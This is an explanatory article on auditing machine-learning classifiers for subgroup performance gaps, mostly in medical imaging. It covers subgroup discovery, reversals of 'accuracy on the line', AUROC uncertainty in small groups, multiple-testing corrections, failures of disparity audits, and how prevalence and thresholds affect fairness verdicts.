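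The view from which an X-ray was taken is a similar case. On a related dataset, the compactness method of Yu and colleagues found a group of healthy patients whose sampled X-rays were all side views. Accuracy was 63% for this group and 91% for healthy patients overall. In CheXpertPlus, the cardiomegaly network had a specificity of 0.94 on both side and front views. Both results can be right because the tasks differ, but finding a low-accuracy group made up of side views doesn't establish that a network does badly on side views in general.

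The method can find strong visual features. When Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, it separated all four combinations. They also tried to use a discovered group, A10, to improve the network. Many patients in A10 had pacemakers, so the team retrained the network with group DRO, using membership of A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

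### Groups where better models do worse

The methods so far look for the weaknesses of one classifier. OODSelect compares many classifiers and looks for cases where the usual ranking reverses.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often also more accurate on new data, such as X-rays from another hospital. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Many have taken it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should lose that accuracy where the shortcut fails.

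Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the pattern can hide its opposite. An invented example with three models makes the arithmetic clear:

| Model | Familiar data | 75% of the new cases | Other 25% | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 74% | 50% | 68.0% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 70% | 71.5% |
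| C | 90% | 70% | 90% | 75.0% |

The models keep their ranking across all the new cases combined. The ranking reverses on three quarters of those cases, but large gains on the remaining quarter hide the reversal.

OODSelect searches data from a new setting for subsets on which models that were more accurate in the original setting tend to be less accurate. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from the original setting, recorded their accuracy there, and ran them on the new data. They then used a gradient-based search to select the examples. They found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the new data.

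*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an article from MIT, where the team works, gives the size of the subsets as 6% to 75% of the new data. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, says in the article that the best model on average could be the worst on those subsets. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. In the invented example, model C is the worst of the three on 75% of the new cases, but only by four points.

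### Could the search create the subsets?

A search that can pick any subset of examples can reverse the ranking of two models even when neither relies on a shortcut. For example, two models might be tested on 1,000 new cases. Both get 650 right and both miss 100. Only the better model gets another 150 right, and only the weaker model gets the remaining 100 right, so their accuracies are 80% and 75%. If the search leaves out the 150 cases that only the better model got right, the better model scores 76% on the remaining 850 and the weaker one scores 88%. Those 850 cases are 85% of the data, and they need not have anything in common.

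It is harder to find a single subset that reverses a trend across thousands of models than one that favours a single weak model, because most accidents that favour one model will not favour the others. The safest check is to choose the subset using some of the models and measure the trend on the rest. If the reversal is an accident of the models used to choose the subset, it should largely disappear.

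An unofficial online summary, *Aggregation Hides OOD Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, lists some of the paper's controls. For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar and the new data was 0.86 over all the new images, −0.60 on the selected 75% and 0.85 on random subsets. The reversal therefore doesn't appear in just any large subset, but this control doesn't test the effect of searching, since the random subsets weren't found by a search.

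The other control tests whether difficulty explains the reversal. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so hard cases alone don't produce the reversal. This control also gives some evidence against wrong labels as the cause. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and be marked wrong. Most good models would get such a case wrong, so many mislabelled images should be among the hardest. Having radiologists relabel a sample of the selected images would be a more reliable check, especially since labels taken from X-ray reports have been poor before.

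*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows in a controlled experiment that a reversal can occur without any search for a subset. The networks were trained on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, and some of the training labels were wrong. They were then tested on new digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate on the new test set as a whole. The usual positive relationship between the two accuracies returned when the training labels were clean, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones.

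For natural data, the best protection is to name the group and test it as a whole, as the human study did. Jarvis, for example, reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients whose heart or central chest cavity was enlarged. These are ordinary diagnoses, so another team could test a new set of models on every patient who has one and see whether the ranking still reverses. Until someone does, claims about how common such reversals are should stay modest. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of pooling different cases, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

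## How to tell a real gap from noise or a misleading comparison

*Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* (Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) tests a model for detecting mild cognitive impairment in 51 older drivers, using sensors in their cars and personal details such as age and sex. Its AUROC was 0.698 overall, 0.429 for women and 0.000 for men. But only one of the 28 men had the condition, so the figure for men depends entirely on where the model ranked him, which was below all the others.

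With a single positive, the AUROC depends entirely on that person's rank. A model guessing at random would rank him last one time in 28. The test design made a low rank even more likely. The team scored each driver with a model trained on the other 50, so the model that scored this man had no men with the condition in its training data, while the models that scored the other men had one.

Moshfeghi and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.000 for men to the mix of drivers. Nine of the ten people with the condition were women, so the model learned to treat being female as a sign of the condition. Predicting from sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.78 on these drivers, higher than the model's. When the team removed the personal details and kept only the sensor data, the AUROC for men rose to 0.667 because the only man with the condition moved up the ranking.

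### How precise is a group's AUROC?

Suppose a classifier guesses on a group with m positives and n negatives. Its measured AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard error of

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

This is the square root of the variance that *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives for scores that carry no information. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5:

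| Positives | Negatives | 95% range for a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0 to 1 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.5 ± 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 ± 0.18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 ± 0.13 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 ± 0.08 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.5 ± 0.05 |

The top two rows are the men and women in the driving study, so neither group's score can be distinguished from guessing. The size of the scarcer class limits how narrow the range can be. With 20 positives, the range can't be narrower than ±0.13, however many negatives there are, and a range of ±0.05 needs at least 128 positives.

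The formula assumes that positives and negatives have the same distribution of scores. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) points out that an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. If half the positives score above every negative and half score below, the AUROC is 0.5 even though the scores depend on the class. In that case, the range with 20 positives is ±0.22 instead of ±0.18.

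The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but patients often appear more than once. One comparison of sensitivity by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two groups with 20 positives and 20 negatives each, the interval for the difference is about ±0.26 near chance. Adding the two groups' intervals of ±0.18 would give ±0.36, which is too wide. Two groups' intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference between them is significant.

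### An audit with four or five patients in a group

Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. They used TMED-2, a dataset of 599 labelled scans from a Boston hospital, which comes with three predefined test sets of 120 scans each. For one of the models, SAMIL, the results by race included these:

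| Group | Scans in each test set | AUROC in each test set | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 105, 100, 106 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Asian | 6, 7, 7 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Black | 5, 4, 4 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The intervals show that the data can't support any conclusion about Black patients, although the scores alone might suggest that the model guesses on them in two of the three test sets. Results for men and women were unstable too, although those groups were much larger. SAMIL's balanced accuracy was 29 points higher for women in the first test set, 4 points higher for men in the second, and 7 points higher for women in the third.

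The intervals from 0 to 1 are probably partly an artefact. The team used the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, with repeats, and rescores the model on each. The other model, PanEcho, ranked the Black patients perfectly in all three test sets, yet its interval also runs from 0 to 1. Resampling a perfect ranking can't produce a wrongly ordered pair, so the zeros most likely come from resamples with only sick or only healthy patients, for which AUROC is undefined. Leaving those resamples out would give an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which would be far more misleading.

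Feeney and colleagues correctly conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether the models work for these groups. A different split of the data wouldn't help much, because all of TMED-2 contains only 27 scans of Black patients, 11 of them without the disease. A guesser's range on all 27 would still be ±0.23.

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. For the smallest groups, even the largest possible gap may not be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each group size. Suppose a program rejects half of all applicants but all four members of one group. Chance alone would produce four rejections one time in 16, or about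 6%, so the result just misses the usual 5% significance level.

Combining attributes quickly makes groups small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies which patients get different predictions from equally good models. It had adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The largest estimated effect had substantial uncertainty. This is common because estimates for small groups vary most by chance, so small groups tend to rank highest by size of gap.

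### Testing many groups at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of groups that have no true gap. If an auditor tests 40 independent groups and none has a gap, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

and the expected number is two. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no true gap) would have to be below 0.00125. That prevents most false alarms but also misses many real gaps.

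The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, instead of the chance of making even one. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k/m × 0.05, where m is the number of tests. Here is an invented list of eight:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
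| 3 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.050 |

Rank 4 is the last rank in the table with a p-value within its limit, so the correction flags the first four groups, including the one at rank 3, even though its p-value is slightly over its own limit. The auditor would flag five groups without any correction and only one with Bonferroni.

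In the driving study, the team compared drivers with and without cognitive impairment on 36 characteristics. Four had p-values below 0.05, but only sex remained significant after the correction. The frequency of hard braking had the fourth smallest p-value, 0.033. Its adjusted value is 0.033 × 36/4, or about 0.30.

These corrections work only if the auditor counts every group tested, including any left out of the report because they looked uninteresting. When a search has picked the groups, it is safest to test them on new data.

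### What meval does

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a free toolbox for this kind of analysis, designed for medical imaging. The user supplies a table of predictions, correct answers and patient details, and sets a minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox calculates a score and an interval for each group. For AUROC in groups of 50 or fewer, and for perfect rankings, it uses a different formula because the usual one is unreliable in those cases.

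To test for a gap, meval uses a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) explains that plain shuffling assumes the groups are alike in every respect, while the auditor wants to know only whether their AUROCs are equal. Two groups with equal AUROCs can have differently spread scores, and the test's false-alarm rate may then differ from the intended one. To correct this in large samples, meval divides each gap by its estimated standard error. It then applies Holm's correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni.

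The toolbox compares each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines the group. For women under 25, the comparison group is everyone aged 25 or over who is not a woman. This needs far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups. But it leaves out young men and older women, so a gap could come from sex, from age or from the combination. The auditor would need further comparisons to find out which.

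### When an audit fails silently

When an audit finds no gap between groups, there may be none, or the audit may have used the wrong variable or too little data. *KAISEN* tests how easily these cases are confused, using simulated patients whose true disparities were known. It covers 16 diseases and 15 personal and social attributes, from sex to housing. It measures disparity as the gap between groups in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

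When there is too little data, a larger gap can be significant less often than a smaller one. The average gap was larger for race (0.27) than for food security (0.19), but the race gap was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases and the food security gap in all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine positives, compared with 123 in the smallest food security group. The age gap of 0.11 was not significant in any disease, but the smallest age group had about 30 positives.

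The paper calculates the smallest gap that each comparison could be expected to detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of positives in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which the paper sets at 0.30. For age, the formula gives a minimum gap of 0.33, three times the observed gap, so we can't tell from the audit whether the age gap was real. The formula is only a rough guide, since the gaps for seven attributes were below their calculated minimums but still significant in all 16 diseases, perhaps because the significance tests pooled three simulated sets of patients.

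Choosing the wrong variable caused a more serious failure. One part of the audit looks for the cause of a gap by changing columns of the patient data that the auditor has chosen as possible stand-ins for group membership. If the model's predictions change a lot, the audit attributes the gap to the model. If they don't, it may attribute the gap to bad labels or report no material disparity. When the auditor chose the right columns and the gap had a single cause, the audit was correct in all 144 cases.

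The researchers then gave the audit unrelated columns in 48 runs where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, so it never identified the model as the cause. Nothing in its output indicated that the columns were wrong. In another 48 runs, the researchers planted both causes. The audit attributed the disparity to the model in 21 runs and to the labels in 27, because its rules allow only one answer.

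These rates come from simulations and don't predict how often real audits fail. But they show why auditors should report the size of a gap beside any explanation of it. A reader who sees a large gap in sensitivity next to a verdict of "no material disparity" will at least know something needs checking.

### Unequal scores from a sound model, equal scores from a faulty one

Even a real gap doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* makes the argument roughly as follows:

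1. The best possible model gives each case its true probability, based on all the evidence in the input. It still makes mistakes when that evidence is ambiguous.
2. Groups often differ in how many ambiguous cases they have or in how common the outcome is, for example because of unequal living conditions.
3. A group's score is an average over its cases, so it depends on that mix.
4. The best possible model will therefore usually score differently in different groups, even with unlimited and representative data.
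5. Equal scores don't show that a model is good for every group either, since it may be doing worse than it could in a group with easier cases.

To put numbers on this, suppose a test result is either clear or unclear. Clear results allow 95% accuracy at best, and unclear ones allow 60%. In group A, 80% of the results are clear, and in group B, 40% are. Three models might then score as follows:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group A with B's mix of cases |
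|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 88% | 74% | 74% |
| Guesses on unclear results | 86% | 68% | 68% |
| Misreads some clear results in group A | 74% | 74% | 67% |

The best possible model has a 14-point gap that retraining can't close without better evidence. The model in the bottom row treats the groups equally by the usual measure, but it scores 14 points lower on group A than it could.

The last column reweights group A's cases so that 40% are clear, as in group B. The paper calls this kind of comparison controlled evaluation, and Wang, Zhang and Oberst used a similar method on chest X-rays. Reweighting correctly removes the gap for the best possible model and reveals the problem in group A for the model in the bottom row. But it also removes the gap for the model that guesses on unclear results, even though that model could do better and its fault mostly harms group B. The paper acknowledges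 that controlled evaluation can't distinguish cases that are hard for everyone from cases that this model handles badly. Comparing the model with a better one, or with expert readers, could help.

The paper also applies the method to US census survey data. Differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but less of it when a model predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding each person's race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, so the other characteristics lacked some relevant information.

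These comparisons assume that the test data represent the people the model will be used on. Selection bias, where some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the data, can make the measured gap misleading. Suppose doctors follow up only the clear results in group B. The best possible model would then score 95% on group B's records and 88% on group A's, even though it would score lower on group B if everyone were included. The model itself would still be right, because selection depended only on evidence available to it.

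Selection causes a worse problem when it depends on the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 unclear cases in group B are sick, but half of the sick patients leave before diagnosis and never enter the data. The records then show 30 sick and 40 healthy patients, or 43% sick. A model trained on those records would call such patients healthy, and that answer would score better than "sick" on a test using similar records. Neither a separate score for group B nor a reweighted one would reveal the error. To correct for it, researchers need to know or assume how patients entered the data.

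### How prevalence and thresholds change the verdict

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, and the disease affects 50% of one and 5% of the other. Accuracy is 85% in the first group and 89.5% in the second, so the classifier seems to do better where the disease is rare. But a positive result is correct 89% of the time in the first group and only 30% of the time in the second. That difference matters to someone with a positive result, but it comes entirely from prevalence. Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern in a skin cancer classifier. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, mostly in line with how common cancer was, but its AUROC did not differ significantly.

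A shared threshold can have the opposite effect, giving groups with similar AUROCs different error rates, as it did for patients at high and low risk of pneumothorax. Suppose that in both groups the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, with the sick averaging 1.5 standard deviations above the healthy. The AUROC is then 0.86 in each group. If everyone in group B scores half a standard deviation lower than similar people in group A, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average healthy person in A, the classifier detects 69% of the sick in A and 50% in B. It gives false alarms for 16% of the healthy in A and 7% in B.

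Sutariya and Petersen saw something like this in chest X-rays. Their network's specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUROC did not. For this label, lower specificity means more sick patients are told that nothing is wrong. The ROC curves were similar, and the shared threshold fell at different points along them. But the test set had only about 35 positives for each label in each racial group, so a difference of 0.1 in AUROC could easily have gone undetected.

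Whether group B should have its own threshold depends on why its scores are lower. If the disease is rarer in B and the scores are accurate probabilities, one threshold treats people with the same risk alike. The classifier then misses more of B's cases because B's risk is lower. If people in B are sicker than people in A with the same score, the scores understate their risk and need correcting. *KAISEN* cites a well-known example, a US programme that used health costs as a measure of health need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking calibration within each group would reveal this problem.

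Using a separate threshold for each group can make error rates much more equal. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, this reduced the gap between insurance groups in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating each group's probabilities reduced the gap in 19 runs and widened it in 28. But separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group when making the decision, and they can lead to different treatment for people with the same risk.

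The right measure also depends on how people use the score. *KAISEN* prioritizes the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate for sepsis alerts, because delay can kill, and calibration for predictions of death in hospital, because doctors and families use the probability itself.

### What a report on a group should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a group's score:

- How the researchers defined the group, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and how many other groups they tested.
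- The number of positives, negatives and separate individuals, and whether the negatives came from the same group.
- The score, the gap from a named comparison group, and an interval for each.
- The smallest gap that the test could reliably have detected.
- The prevalence, the threshold, and the sensitivity, specificity and calibration within the group.
- How cases entered the test set, and how accurate the labels are for this group.

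Researchers should call a non-significant result with a wide interval "unresolved", not "no gap". To claim there is no important gap, they should first say how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole interval is smaller than that. The commercial pneumothorax detector passed such a test for patients without chest drains.

*Same Model, Different People* gives some evidence that the distinction between settled and unsettled verdicts matters. It reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives, and treats a pass or fail as unsettled if the interval contains the pass mark. When the researchers reran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, 6 of the 17 unsettled verdicts changed, and none of the 43 settled ones did. A minimum of 30 is still quite low, since the AUROC of random guessing with 30 of each would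 range over 0.5 ± 0.15.

For unresolved groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data or combining similar groups. If neither is possible and there is reason to suspect harm, it recommends looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.
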